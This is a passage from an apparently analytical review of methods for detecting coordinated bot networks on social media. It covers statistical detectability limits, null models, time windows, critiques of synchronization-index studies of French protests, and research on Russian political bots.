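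The filters also removed about half of the operations' 9,822 accounts and more than 96% of the ordinary ones before the test. The results therefore cover only accounts active enough to compare, which excludes quiet bots. The model also leaves out timing, topics and communities. Because shuffling assumes that anyone might have shared anything, the followers of the imaginary protest page would still look coordinated.

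### Groups too small or too faint to find

Some groups may leave too little evidence for any method. Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä (2026), in *Statistical Detectability of Coordination*, also from October, calculated where that limit lies. They start with pairs of accounts that acted on the same item and measure the average time from one account's action to the other's next one. They compare this with 100 random versions of the timing, combine the results for all the items the pair shared, and convert the pair's p-value into a score:

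*Y* = −ln *p* − 1

This score averages 0 among independent pairs. A p-value of 0.05 gives a score of about 2, and a p-value of 0.5 gives about −0.3. The average score within a coordinated group, μ, measures the strength of the group's signal.

Now put all the scores in a grid with one row and one column for each of the *n* accounts. If *k* of them are coordinated, their scores form a *k* × *k* block with a higher average than the rest, though its rows and columns may be scattered across the grid. Mathematicians call finding such a block the planted submatrix problem. Its solution gives two limits. Detection is "impossible" if μ is below the smaller of

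√[2 ln(*n*/*k*) / (*k* − 1)] and √2 *n* / *k*²

and "easy" if μ is above the smaller of

√*n* / (*k* − 1) and √[2*n*(*n* − 1)] / [*k*(*k* − 1)]

Between these limits, detection is "hard". "Impossible" means that, for any test, the probability of a false alarm plus the probability of missing the group is at least 0.34. "Easy" means that at least one of two fast tests works. The first adds up every score in the grid, which helps with large groups. The second calculates the grid's largest eigenvalue, a number that rises when the same set of accounts have high scores with one another.

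The formulas give these approximate limits:

| Accounts in the collection | Accounts in the group | Impossible below μ = | Easy above μ = |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 50 | 0.56 | 6.5 |
| 100,000 | 100 | 0.37 | 3.2 |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.31 | 1.0 |

For 100 accounts among 100,000, detection becomes easy when a typical pair in the group has a p-value of about 0.015. With a weaker signal, an exhaustive search might still find the group, but nobody could carry it out because there are more than 10³⁴⁰ ways to choose 100 accounts from 100,000. Collecting fewer irrelevant accounts helps a great deal, as the last row shows. A small botnet in a huge protest hashtag can therefore be much harder to find than the same botnet in a narrow discussion.

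The theory also supports the premise that weak signs are stronger evidence when combined. If a group coordinates equally through *M* independent kinds of action, each limit falls by a factor of √*M*, so with four kinds, detection requires half as much signal from each.

Pooling evidence from several kinds of action helped less in real operations. Iannucci and colleagues examined seven kinds of action in 26 labelled operations, but the average pair of accounts had shared items in only 1.34 of the seven. Different members of an operation also did different things. Pooling the evidence made an operation easy to detect only if at least one kind of action already did so on its own.

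### How the choice of null model changes the result

Iannucci and colleagues tried four null models. All of them keep the items that each account acted on and randomise only the timing, so they test whether accounts acted unusually close together, not whether they chose unusually similar items. The proportions below count each kind of action in each operation as a separate case, along with the pooled evidence:

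| What the null model preserves | Cases classed as easy |
|---|---|
| The period in which anyone used that kind of action | 84% |
| The period in which each account was active | 81% |
| Each account's active dates and usual hours | 54% |
| The times at which people acted on each item | 36% |

The models that preserve less make more operations look detectable, partly because they count ordinary habits as coordination. Two people can look synchronised because they always post after work or because they react at once to a shocking video. To avoid these mistakes, a model has to account for people's usual hours and for the video's sudden popularity. None of the four models accounts for both, although a protest often involves both.

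A stricter model can also hide evidence of coordination. Suppose only two accounts ever share a link, and they do so seconds apart. The fourth model redraws their times from all the times that link was shared, which are just those two. The random times can't be further apart than the real ones, so the real timing doesn't look unusual.

The theory predicted fairly well where detection would work. The researchers scored their eigenvalue method by F1, which penalizes both missed accounts and false alarms and is 1 for a perfect result. In cases classed as easy, the median score was between 0.39 and 0.48, depending on the null model. In those classed as hard or impossible, it was at most 0.04. The best combination, retweets with each account's active period preserved, scored 0.62, while the best earlier method scored 0.39. But the researchers gave the new method the number of accounts to look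 for, which someone investigating a new protest wouldn't know.

The good results may also be partly due to how the dataset sampled ordinary users. It included at most 100 posts from each, all from dates when the operation was active. The second null model spreads an account's posts over its whole active period, so the same quick match is much less likely under that model for an operation's account with a long history than for an ordinary user. The models that separated the two groups best may have relied on this difference.

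The most worrying result is that a significant p-value for a cluster's density is not evidence that somebody arranged the cluster. In the cases classed as impossible, across all four null models, one search method returned a set of accounts significantly denser than chance 77 times out of 81, but it did better than random guessing at finding the operation only 19 times. Even the pooled evidence often led to groups made up mostly of ordinary users, whose signal was at least 1.5 times as strong as the operation's.

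The limits are approximate. The theory assumes one uniform group, but an operation may have several teams. It also treats pairs as independent, although the pairs AB and AC both depend on A. If A posts at a busy moment, both pairs may look synchronised. Many pairs also have no shared activity to test, so some cases labelled "impossible" may be solvable. This could explain why the search sometimes succeeded in those cases.

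### Testing time windows on known operations

Researchers can learn which time windows work by comparing a detector's results with labelled operations. Earlier comparisons of windows could not show this. In *Setting the clock*, Panayiotou, Mannocci and Tesconi (2026) connected accounts that reposted the same content in 14 operations, using seven windows from ten seconds to one day. They combined each window with the next one, searched for clusters, and checked how many members of each cluster belonged to the operation.

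Short windows usually produced the purest clusters, but for some operations they rarely produced any. Even in short windows, operations from Egypt and the United Arab Emirates, and from Ghana and Nigeria, formed clusters consisting mostly of their own accounts more than 80% of the time. One operation each from Armenia and Venezuela almost never did. Longer windows could reveal slower operations but also brought in ordinary users who had reposted the same things.

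These purity figures somewhat overstate how well the method would work in practice. Panayiotou and colleagues calculated them only for windows that contained at least one cluster in which most accounts belonged to the operation. A researcher without labels couldn't tell which windows had no such cluster, and so couldn't exclude them.

Overlapping the windows made little difference, but Panayiotou and colleagues acknowledge that combining consecutive windows already reunites many posts that a boundary would have separated. A method that treats each block separately could still miss those matches, so the result does not necessarily contradict the estimate by Magelinski and colleagues that fixed blocks miss half of all matches.

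They also found that, with one-minute windows, the largest Egyptian and Emirati cluster consisted almost entirely of the operation's accounts, but those accounts seldom had more than one repost in common within a window. Requiring several matches within a minute would therefore have removed many correct ties.

The time window that suits one country's campaigns can also change over the years. *Inductive detection of influence operations via graph learning* reports that rapid link-sharing was at or barely above the baseline in Chinese and Iranian campaigns identified in 2019. It was much more common in campaigns from the same countries identified in 2020 and 2021, at levels comparable to an earlier Russian campaign. A short window would have worked on the later Chinese and Iranian campaigns but missed the 2019 ones.

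An alternative to a fixed time cutoff is to reduce a match's weight gradually as the gap between the two actions grows. *Detecting Coordinated Activities Through Temporal, Multiplex, and Collaborative Analysis* (Iannucci, Muratore and colleagues, 2025) makes the weight fall exponentially with the gap, and also lowers it if many accounts used the item. Two accounts that repeat an action for weeks can then build up a strong tie without ever posting in the same minute. Researchers still have to choose how quickly the weight falls, but they avoid counting a match at 59 seconds in full and ignoring one at 61.

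### Varied timing and machine-written text

These methods depend on reuse, so an operator who understands them can try to evade detection by varying what the accounts do. Timing is the easiest thing to vary, and *Coordinated link sharing on Facebook* (2025) calls changing it "trivially easy". If a program spreads its accounts' posts randomly over a day, two accounts that share the same link will do so within five minutes of each other only about 0.7% of the time. A detector with a five-minute window would find almost no ties, even if every account shared the same links.

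A method that ignores timing, such as the one by Silva and colleagues, could still detect the shared links. But the operator could hide those links among hundreds of irrelevant ones, a tactic that Iannucci, Muratore and colleagues call dilution. Dilution works best against detectors that combine every kind of action into one network, so these researchers keep the kinds of action separate.

Schoch and colleagues expect workers to copy messages because writing original ones is tedious, but language models remove that reason and can also give each account its own interests and style. In his review, Cresci expected such tools to make individual bots indistinguishable from people, and saw this as a reason to concentrate on groups. That reasoning holds only if the accounts in a group still share some habit other than copying messages.

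Varied behaviour makes each comparison between accounts less informative, though the number of pairs stays the same. When the eigenvalue test sets the detection limit, halving the average signal roughly doubles the size of the smallest botnet the test can find. An operator can therefore run more accounts without becoming easier to detect, as long as the accounts resemble one another less.

Hiding coordination also makes the accounts less effective at promoting their message. Posts spread over a day are less likely to push a hashtag into the trending list than the same posts made in ten minutes, and accounts that mostly discuss football and cooking spend less of their time on the campaign. Operators in a hurry, as many are during a crisis, may have to accept more similarity between their accounts than those who start months earlier.

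## Observing the French protests: data from 2020, 2021 and 2023

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University have applied both kinds of search to tweets about protests against the French government, scoring accounts with BotHunter and measuring how closely they acted together. The results should be interpreted cautiously because one dataset is labelled with the wrong year and several published figures contradict one another.

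### The protests behind the "2021" label

In the 2026 thesis, Ng gives a dataset called "2021 French Protests" a synchronisation score of 4.16. Despite its name, the dataset contains tweets from 2020 about a different dispute, not the summer 2021 marches against France's Covid health pass.

The score first appeared under the name "CharlieHebdo shooting 2020" in a preprint, *A Combined Synchronization Index for Grassroots Activism on Social Media* (Ng and Carley, 2022). The dataset contains 643,956 tweets from 219,188 accounts, collected from 3 August to 9 November 2020. The journal version, *A combined synchronization index for evaluating collective action social media* (Ng and Carley, 2023), has the same dates, totals and score. The thesis cites this study as the source of its table, and the other scores match exactly, so Ng evidently renamed the data. *Ranking Synchronized Users on Social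 Media* (Ng, 2023), a plain-language summary, also calls the event the Charlie Hebdo shooting.

The older name is also misleading. The index study describes the tweets in one place as covering the anniversary of the January 2015 shooting at the satirical magazine Charlie Hebdo, and in another as covering the trial of the suspects, which opened in September 2020. But half of the eight hashtags used to collect the tweets, such as #boycottfranceproducts and #macronapologizeToMuslims, concern a later dispute. On 16 October 2020, an Islamist murdered Samuel Paty, a teacher who had shown a class the magazine's cartoons of the prophet Muhammad. President Emmanuel Macron vowed to protect the right to publish such cartoons, and crowds in several Muslim countries called for a boycott of France.

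Protests over the cartoons continued into April 2021, when a Pakistani party held mass rallies to demand the expulsion of the French ambassador. This may be why the thesis describes the protests as lasting from "2020 to 2021", but the tweets stop in November 2020.

The thesis also lists 343,000 users and 644,000 posts for its 2021 and 2023 French data together. The user total includes both collections, but the post total leaves out the 270,342 tweets from 2023, which would bring it to about 914,000.

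*Do you hear the people sing?* (Ng and Carley, 2023), which compares the 2020 tweets with tweets about the 2023 pension protests, gives a third set of dates for the earlier collection. A table in the paper lists them as 3–9 August 2020, more than two months before Paty's murder. This is presumably a mistaken shortening of "3 Aug–9 Nov". The same table lists 219,188 tweets from 219,435 users, which is impossible if every user posted at least one tweet. In the index study, 219,188 is the number of users, not tweets.

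The label "French protests" also fits the 2020 data loosely. Only 5.4% of the users gave France as their location, compared with 11.5% for Pakistan and 7.2% for Turkey.

### How the Combined Synchronization Index works

The Combined Synchronization Index summarises matches between accounts at three levels. Two accounts match if they use the same hashtag, link or mention within five minutes of each other. Ng and Carley count the matches for each type of action and normalise the counts to a common scale. For each pair of accounts, they add the normalised counts, subtract the number of action types on which the pair matched, and multiply the result by that number.

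If *h*, *l* and *m* are the normalised counts for hashtags, links and mentions, and *k* is the number of action types on which the two accounts matched, then the pair score should be

*P*(*u*, *v*) = (*h* + *l* + *m* − *k*) × *k*

The preprint, the journal version and the thesis all omit the brackets that make the subtraction happen before the multiplication. Read literally, the printed formula is *h* + *l* + *m* − *k*², which can reverse the ranking. For example, a pair with a normalised count of 5 for hashtags alone scores 4 with or without the brackets. A pair with 3 for hashtags and 2 for links scores 6 with the brackets but only 1 without them. Ng and Carley want pairs that match in more ways to rank higher, so they almost certainly meant the bracketed formula.

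The difference matters little for the Charlie Hebdo data, because about 93% of the synchronising users matched others on only one type of action, and the two formulas give the same result when *k* is 1. It could matter more for the study's tweets about the film *Black Panther*, where 39% matched on two or three types.

Ng and Carley don't define the normalisation, so readers can't recalculate the scores from the formula alone. They can't have scaled each count to between 0 and 1, because the counts would then never add up to more than *k* and no pair could score above zero, yet the published averages are all close to or above 1.

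At the next level, each account gets the sum

*A*(*u*) = Σᵥ *S*(*u*, *v*) × *P*(*u*, *v*)

where *S*(*u*, *v*) is the original number of matches between the two accounts. Ng and Carley call this a weighted average, but the formula doesn't divide by anything. An account can therefore get a high score by matching a great many others a few times each, as an ordinary user of a busy hashtag might.

The network score is the average of *A* over only those accounts that matched at least one other. A discussion in which a tiny group posts in lockstep and everyone else acts independently could therefore score higher than one in which most accounts match occasionally.

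Other analysts can calculate the index with ORA, a network analysis program. According to Ng, Carnegie Mellon has taught students and executives to use it. Some of them may well mistake a network score for a measure of how organised a protest is.

### Six events on one scale

Ng and Carley calculated the network score for six events, first with each type of action separately and then with all three:

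| Event | Hashtags | Mentions | Links | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US primaries, 2020 | 37.69 | 1.01 | 39.30 | 33.73 |
| Reopen America protests, 2020 | 49.10 | 1.03 | 5.89 | 12.42 |
| Capitol riot, 2021 | 7.76 | 1.03 | 38.28 | 9.05 |
| Charlie Hebdo and the boycott of France, 2020 | 2.06 | 3.02 | 1.02 | 4.16 |
| *Black Panther* release, 2018 | 23.29 | 2.07 | 10.49 | 2.81 |
| Covid vaccine release, 2021 | 7.06 | 1.09 | 19.62 | 2.57 |

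The Charlie Hebdo discussion was the least synchronised of the six by hashtags and by links, but the most synchronised by mentions. Ng and Carley see such differences as the reason to combine the actions. But combining them does not settle which action best reveals coordination, and readers cannot tell from the single score of 4.16 that mentions set this discussion apart.

The scores probably also depend on how busy a discussion was. The Charlie Hebdo collection averages about 23 tweets every five minutes, although the rate must have been much higher at the peak of the boycott. The primaries collection averages at least 590, which gives strangers far more chances to match. Volume can't fully explain the scores, because the Reopen America data average only about 8 tweets every five minutes and have the second-highest score. Ng and Carley accept that some of the synchronisation in the two highest-scoring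 events could be coincidental.

The researchers' method may add to the coincidental matches. They gathered the tweets by searching for particular hashtags, and they don't mention removing those hashtags before looking for matches in either version of the study. If they kept the hashtags, any two strangers who tweeted #charliehebdo within five minutes of each other would count as synchronised.

The scores also have an arithmetical problem. The study labels every account as a bot or a human, so the network score should fall between the average scores for the two groups. It does for Charlie Hebdo, where bots average 4.12, humans 4.18 and the whole network 4.16. For Reopen America, bots average 7.37 and humans 7.22, yet the network score is 12.42. The *Black Panther* score is also above both averages, and the vaccine score is below both. Accounts that BotHunter couldn't score might explain this,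 but the study doesn't mention any. Without an explanation, the ranking of the six events is unreliable.

Ng and Carley also argue that the index generalises because its scores did not differ significantly between social activism events and political ones. But with four events in one group and two in the other, a test would probably detect only the most extreme differences.

### Bots and people in the Charlie Hebdo data

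If a network of bots had been driving the Charlie Hebdo discussion, we would expect bots to match one another especially often. They didn't. The table compares the results with those for the Capitol riot, using tweets from 1 to 7 January 2021 with hashtags such as #stopthesteal:

| Measure | Charlie Hebdo | Capitol riot |
|---|---|---|
| Average pair score: two bots | 1.04 | 1.07 |
| Average pair score: two humans | 1.20 | 1.15 |
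| Average pair score: a bot and a human | 1.23 | 1.18 |
| Average account score: bots | 4.12 | 7.44 |
| Average account score: humans | 4.18 | 13.29 |
| Clustering among bots | 0.177 | 0.785 |
| Clustering among humans | 0.381 | 0.245 |

"Bot" here means an account with a BotHunter score above 0.70, and "human" means any other account.

Ng and Carley emphasise that mixed pairs have the highest average score. They conclude that bots and humans were "working together to push a common narrative", and warn that bots may be manipulating people. The gap of 0.03 between mixed pairs and human pairs is far too small to support these inferences. The study reports no margin of error for the pair scores, and in the primaries data the two averages are equal. An automated news feed and a protester can both tweet #macron around the same time without either influencing the other.

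The clustering figures measure how often an account's partners are also tied to each other. The global clustering coefficient is

*C* = 3 × number of triangles / number of connected triples

A connected triple is an account with ties to two others, and it forms a triangle if those two also share a tie. *C* is 0 if no connected triples form triangles and 1 if all of them do.

About 18% of triples were closed among the Charlie Hebdo bots, compared with 38% among humans and 51% in the whole network. The overall figure can be higher than the other two only if triples that included both bots and humans were closed even more often. People and bots were evidently joining the same bursts of activity, which would make sense if both were reacting to the same news.

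In the Capitol data, 79% of triples among bots were closed, compared with 25% among humans. Ng and Carley take this as evidence that the bots were actively synchronising with each other, but clustering is a poor measure of deliberate coordination in this kind of network. If 100 strangers use one hashtag within the same five minutes, each is tied to all the others, and *C* is 1. High clustering among the Capitol bots could mean that one operator ran them, or that they all posted during a few busy moments.

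The account scores also suggest the opposite, since humans averaged nearly twice as high as bots. Ng and Carley acknowledge the conflict and attribute it to the difference between analyzing individual accounts and the whole network. That may be right, but an analyst could then choose whichever measure gives the expected answer.

They also suggest that synchronised bots may have helped turn online anger into protests and riots, because bots dominated the network graphs for the Capitol riot and Reopen America. The French case counts against treating bot dominance as a warning sign. Humans dominated that graph, yet the dispute brought tens of thousands of people onto the streets in countries such as Pakistan and Bangladesh.

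Ng and Carley left out retweets, quote tweets and replies to study posts that users had written deliberately. This makes sense for studying who creates content, but many bots are built to amplify it. The Rome bots in the 2017 spambot study promoted one candidate through retweets, all of which this method would have missed. The data therefore show no sign that bots led the production of English-language posts, but they can't rule out a large network of bots that spread them.

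### Comparing the cartoon dispute with the pension protests

In March 2023 the French government used a constitutional power, Article 49.3, to force through a law raising the retirement age from 62 to 64. Strikes and protests followed. Ng and Carley collected 270,342 tweets by 124,031 users from 23 March to 5 April and compared them with the 2020 data.

Ng and Carley built two networks for each protest. The first connected users who posted the same link within five minutes of each other. The second connected users who wrote tweets with similar meanings, regardless of when they posted them. To compare tweets, Ng and Carley removed links, hashtags and mentions, then used a language model to turn the remaining text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They counted two tweets as similar if their cosine similarity was above 0.70. They chose this threshold because earlier studies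 had used values from 0.60 to 0.80.

In both networks, they kept only ties whose weight was more than one standard deviation above the average. They then merged the networks, ignored the weights of the remaining ties, and searched for clusters with the Louvain method.

The text network is better at finding agreement than copying. Thousands of people who think Macron insulted their prophet will write sentences with much the same meaning, and people who quote the same verse of the Quran will use the same words. Ng and Carley found a large cluster of users quoting the Quran in 2020, but a shared religion explains it at least as well as one operator running the accounts.

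Several of the study's figures need correcting or explaining. The percentages of accounts below are new calculations from its counts:

| | 2020 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts | about 219,000 | 124,031 |
| Accounts labelled as bots | 37,318 | 29,196 |
| Bot share as published | 5.80% | 23.54% |
| Bots as a share of accounts | 17.0% | 23.5% |
| Accounts flagged by matching links | 10,350 (4.7%) | 120,445 (97.1%) |
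| Accounts flagged by similar text | 82,811 (37.7%) | 12,256 (9.9%) |
| Transitivity | 0.189 | 0.425 |
| Fragmentation | 0 | 0.714 |

The published bot share for 2020, 5.80%, is wrong because it is the number of bots (37,318) divided by the number of tweets (643,956). The 2023 figure correctly divides bots by users. Calculated that way for both years, the bot share rose from 17% in 2020 to 23.5% in 2023, not fourfold as in the published figures.

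Even this smaller rise may not be real. Users averaged about three tweets each in the 2020 data and about two in 2023, far fewer than the 20 that Ng recommends for a stable label. Unless the researchers also scored the accounts' earlier tweets, many of the labels could easily have changed with a little more data. Both shares are also close to the average of about 20% that Ng found across countries in a much larger dataset, so neither protest stands out as having an unusually high share of bots.

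The comparison's abstract reports more bot activity in 2020, while its results section reports a higher percentage of bots in 2023. Both could be true if the abstract refers to the raw number of bots, but those numbers aren't comparable because the 2020 collection lasted 14 weeks and the 2023 one lasted only two. The study is also inconsistent about whether the bots were more clustered in 2020 or in 2023.

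The number of accounts flagged by matching links in 2023 is even less credible. It would mean that 97% of users shared the same link as someone else within five minutes, and did so often enough to pass a filter meant to remove weak ties. Yet the typical user posted only about twice. The study's list of popular websites also makes the number very unlikely. The five leading sites for bots and the five for humans account for only 6,075 links in 2023, compared with 35,492 in 2020, when the method supposedly flagged far fewer accounts.

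The link and text figures for 2023 may have been swapped, but then 97% of users would have written similar text, which is hardly more believable. The swap would also make 2023 the more synchronised year on both measures, whereas according to the abstract, synchrony was much higher in 2020.

Ng and Carley describe the 2023 network as "hub-and-spoke", with a core group that passes messages to users at the edges, and see this as a possible new way of organising protests. The published statistics don't fit that description. Transitivity, or the global clustering coefficient, should be low in a hub-and-spoke network because the spokes have few ties to one another. They write that transitivity was higher in 2020, but their table shows it was more than twice as high in 2023. Fragmentation usually means the share of pairs with no path between them. It should be near zero in a hub-and-spoke network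 because the hub connects everybody, but the reported value is 0.714.

### What the comparison can still show

The errors do not affect the users' locations or the examples of what they wrote, which clearly show that the two discussions were different in kind. In 2020 an international audience argued about religion and a boycott. In 2023 more than 58% of users gave France as their location, and they discussed police violence, Macron and the use of Article 49.3. A difference in network structure between the two years could reflect this rather than any change in how activists or bots operate.

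BotHunter probably classified a good many automated news feeds as human. One of the most common sources of links in 2020 was dlvr.it, a service that automatically posts new articles from a website's feed. Accounts labelled as human shared 2,269 of these links, while accounts labelled as bots shared 1,894. However, there were about five times as many accounts labelled as human, and some people may have copied the links by hand.

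For 2023, Ng and Carley note many links to Ko-fi, where supporters send money to artists and other creators, and to the streaming sites Twitch and Kick. They conclude that activists were raising funds and broadcasting from the protests. Some probably were, since several tweets advertised Telegram channels with live coverage. But they do not report whom the Ko-fi pages were raising money for. Musicians, gamers and spammers also attach popular hashtags to their own advertisements, as the suspected bots in the Crimean case seem to have done. Checking a sample of the linked pages would have shown whether they were connected to the protests.

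Both collections are limited to tweets in English. For 2020, this excludes most of what people wrote in Urdu, Turkish, Arabic and French. For 2023, it excludes most of the protesters' own conversation, and the search terms #frenchprotest2023 and #pensionreformprotest were also in English. The tweets therefore mainly show how people presented the protests to foreigners.

One of the 2023 example tweets, "A tractor loads the water cannon of the police", raises doubts about even the language filter. The French verb *charger* can mean "to load" or "to charge", and a tractor charging at a water cannon makes much more sense. Somebody seems to have machine-translated the tweet from French, either before posting it or while preparing the study. Translation would make the text comparison less reliable, because it can give different sentences the same stock phrasing.

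Ng and Carley also describe their data as a 1% sample of Twitter. They probably captured much more than 1% of the relevant tweets, because Twitter's filtered stream normally supplied every tweet that matched a search until the matches exceeded about 1% of the site's total traffic. In that case, tweets would have gone missing mostly at the busiest moments, when a coordinated campaign is also most likely to be active. If each tweet had instead had only a 1% chance of being included, the data would contain both tweets from just one in 10,000 matching pairs.

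### Inauthentic accounts in the 2021 health-pass protests

The 2021 protests in France began after Macron announced on 12 July that people would need a health pass to enter places such as cinemas and theatres. The pass showed that its holder had been vaccinated or had recently tested negative for Covid. On 17 July more than 100,000 people marched against it.

Hanley (2021), in *Far-right French political accounts alongside inauthentic Twitter users*, examined the online side of these protests for the Digital Forensic Research Lab, which investigates disinformation. Hanley looked at which accounts promoted the protest hashtags, then compared their names, profiles, topics and retweets, without using bot scores or a coordination network.

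One group consisted of 67 regional accounts named after Les Patriotes, a small far-right party, nearly all with the party's name followed by a number. Few had many followers. They seemed to exist only to repeat messages from the party's main account and from its leader, Florian Philippot, who announced a run for president during the protests. They were plainly coordinated, and some may have been automated. Hanley discusses them under a heading that mentions "inauthentic accounts", but since they carried the party's name, there is little reason to call them inauthentic unless somebody outside the party ran them. They resemble the regional accounts of the Australian broadcaster 7News.

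The label better fits two other personas that Hanley also called inauthentic, "Le Général" and "L'Infirmier" (the nurse). Their accounts kept disappearing and returning under slightly different names. Hanley found at least 34 versions of Le Général and seven of L'Infirmier. One L'Infirmier account retweeted versions of Le Général nearly 500 times, and a Le Général account retweeted versions of L'Infirmier 159 times. The two also used similar backgrounds, discussed the same topics and chose new names in the same way.

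Hanley concluded that it was "very possible" that one person or organisation ran both. This inference is reasonable and appropriately cautious, since two friends with the same opinions might also promote each other and copy each other's tricks for getting back onto Twitter after a suspension. The evidence can be explained without software, because one determined person could open 41 accounts by hand over several months. If the versions of each persona appeared one after another, they would also have looked like two supporters rather than 41.

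Whether these accounts had any effect on the protests is much less clear. Hanley calls the protests "ostensibly organic" but argues that far-right and inauthentic accounts "likely magnified the issue in the protesters' eyes", an effect the report doesn't measure. The two personas retweeted each other about 660 times, while the protest hashtags appeared in hundreds of thousands of tweets. Hanley also notes that an unknown share of those tweets came from people arguing against the protesters.

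One angry video, posted the day after Macron's speech by an account with only 232 followers, had more than 239,000 views by 3 August. Hanley's interpretation of this as a sign of real outrage is plausible, but he does not report who shared the video. Checking the 6,200 retweets and quote tweets might have shown whether inauthentic accounts helped the video spread at first.

The Combined Synchronization Index would have missed most of what Hanley found, because it ignores retweets. A network based on shared retweets should easily connect the 67 party accounts, but it could still miss the two personas, because each new version of a persona starts with an empty history and detectors often discard accounts with only a few actions. Comparing account names and profile pictures would work better for the personas, much as Pacheco and colleagues found connections through shared user names.

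## Bot activity followed over months around protests and crises

The 2023 French collection covers two weeks in the middle of the protests, so it can't show whether the suspected bots had been just as active a month earlier. Observing accounts for months or years gives researchers that baseline. It can also show when the accounts were created, how long they lasted and whether they moved on to other subjects.

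A burst of posts when a protest begins is weak evidence of bot activity on its own, because people post more then too. To learn much from timing, researchers have to compare suspected bots' behaviour during the protest with their own behaviour on quiet days and with other users' behaviour during the protest. Few studies make both comparisons.

### Bots on Russian political Twitter

In *Detecting Bots on Russian Political Twitter* (2017), Stukal, Sanovich and colleagues at New York University studied bots on Russian-language Twitter from February 2014 to December 2015, a period that included the annexation of Crimea and the fighting in eastern Ukraine. They could not rely on Botometer, because it judged an account as it was on the day of the query. By then Twitter might have deleted the account, or its owner might have changed how it was used. They therefore built a detector that worked on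 stored tweets.

Researchers trained the detector on accounts that more than 50 Russian undergraduates had labelled over 15 weeks, according to Washington Square News' *NYU Researchers Make Breakthrough in Russian Bot Detection* (2018). At least five students judged each account, and the researchers kept only accounts on which the students largely agreed.

The detector was an ensemble, which combines the results of several classifiers. The researchers drew ten random samples of the labelled accounts and trained four different classifiers on each. Each group of four counted as a vote for "bot" only if all four classified the account as a bot, and the detector labelled the account a bot only if most of the ten groups did.

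Requiring all four classifiers to agree reduces false alarms but misses more bots. If each classifier caught 80% of bots and their misses were independent, the rule would catch only 41%. The classifiers were trained on the same labels, so their errors can't be fully independent, and the actual loss would be smaller. But all four could also misclassify a person whom the students mistook for a bot.

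On most days, bots produced more than half of the tweets from accounts that actively discussed Russian politics. The software used for posting was among the best predictors of whether an account was a bot. Most bots did not tweet about politics much more often than people did, so tweet frequency alone would have been a poor way to identify them. Bots most commonly posted news headlines, often without a link to the story, and the researchers suggested they did this to push stories or outlets up search rankings.

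It would be easy to read "more than half" as a measure of government propaganda. The same researchers checked this in a 2019 memo for PONARS Eurasia, a network of scholars, using 36 million tweets from 2014 to 2018. Their detector labelled more than 450,000 of 1.88 million accounts as bots. They set aside roughly 330,000 that had posted too little to reveal a political leaning, and a second classifier sorted the rest by their words, hashtags and links:

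| Leaning | Bots | Share of tweets that were retweets | Average copies of each repeated text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pro-Kremlin | 32,479 | 66% | 0.97 |
| Neutral | 55,730 | 7% | 6.66 |
| Pro-opposition | 20,881 | 73% | 0.27 |
| Pro-Kyiv | 10,993 | 71% | 0.04 |

Only about 27% of these bots supported the Kremlin. The neutral group was a mixed one that included automated news feeds.

The last column gives the average number of times each group posted a repeated text that was not a retweet. Neutral bots posted 84% of these copies. A search for identical text in this collection would therefore return mostly neutral bots and miss most of the political bots' activity, which was retweeting.

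Political bots wrote very few tweets of their own, which explains part of the difference. Neutral bots posted seven times as many copies as pro-Kremlin bots, but only about twice as many relative to the number of original tweets. Text matching can also catch an occasional mass posting. Pro-Kremlin bots posted one text 10,210 times, while neutral bots posted no text more than 2,592 times.

Matching accounts by their retweets would find more of the political bots, but it would also match more human users. Pro-opposition bots concentrated their retweets heavily on two accounts, including that of the opposition leader Alexei Navalny, whom many real supporters presumably also retweeted.

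The timing was no better at separating the groups, because their activity tended to rise and fall together. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two series rise and fall in exactly the same order, was 0.60 between neutral and pro-Kremlin bots and 0.76 between neutral and pro-Kyiv bots. The researchers attribute this to the same political events. News feeds get busier in a crisis because there is more news, so you can't tell from a burst of activity whose side an account is on. Pro-Kremlin bots were most active at the height of the Ukrainian crisis in 2014, which fits the idea that somebody was directing them, but the shared timing makes this weak evidence.

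Most of the bots were created in 2012 or 2013, before the crisis, so they were probably not made for it. However, the researchers kept only bots with more than 100 tweets before 2016 or more than 10 afterwards. This filter would have removed many accounts opened for a single event and then abandoned.

### Street protests and online opposition

In *Why Botter*, Stukal, Sanovich and colleagues (2022) asked what triggers pro-government bots. The bots might try to keep people away from street protests or to drown out the opposition online. The study followed 1,516 bots from 2015 to 2018, chosen because the classifiers had labeled them automated and pro-government with especially high confidence. An earlier estimate put the total number of such bots at around 30,000.

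To identify street protests, the researchers used a database of events drawn from news reports, checked it by hand and kept protests with at least 1,000 participants. To measure online activity, they counted tweets from 15 accounts belonging to activists, independent journalists and sympathetic news outlets. They classified a day as a spike if these accounts posted at least five times as much as on a typical day in the surrounding two months. Only two of the 24 spikes fell on days of street protest, so the researchers could separate the effects of street protests from those of online activity.

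The statistical model gave each bot its own usual posting rate and its own reaction to events, and allowed for differences between months. The researchers also chose ten random days without protests to see how large an "effect" would appear on those days. They corrected for 191 statistical tests.

| Possible reaction | On days of street protest | On days of online spikes |
|---|---|---|
| Posting more | About a quarter of a tweet more per bot | About one tweet more per bot |
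| Retweeting a wider range of accounts | Increase | Increase about twice as large |
| Mentioning Vladimir Putin more | Fewer mentions | About half a tweet more per bot |
| Mentioning Navalny more | Very small increase | Barely different from random days |

The bots reacted more to online activity in every respect except mentions of Navalny. The study reports a 2.7-fold difference in volume. Dividing one tweet by a quarter of a tweet gives four, but both figures are rounded.

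The researchers call the effect on each bot relatively small, though together the bots produced about 1,500 extra tweets on a spike day, or about one per bot. That may not have been small compared with their usual activity, since the 1,516 bots posted a little over a million tweets in four years, an average of less than one tweet per bot every two days. Many bots were probably active for only part of that time, so their usual rate while active would have been higher.

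The timing could have arisen without an operator reacting to events. The collection contained only tweets that matched keywords about Russian politics, so a bot that posted the same number of headlines every day would seem busier whenever more of the news was political. A big story could also have prompted both the opposition accounts and the bots to post. The researchers found that the topics that stood out on days of street protest concerned the protests or their causes, but they did not check the topics during the online spikes, where the effect was larger.

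The researchers also considered whether programmers had set the bots to respond to activists' tweets. They thought this unlikely because, on spike days, activists posted at least five times as much as usual while each bot posted only about one extra tweet. This rules out bots that responded to every tweet, but bots with a daily limit could still have produced this pattern.

An investigator can't use this finding to identify bots by when they post. The researchers had already classified the accounts as bots before they measured when those accounts posted. Real supporters of Putin may also have posted more on the same 24 days, and the main comparison was between different days for the same bots, not between bots and people. Stukal and colleagues leave open who ran the bots, noting that businessmen and politicians might do so to show loyalty to the government.

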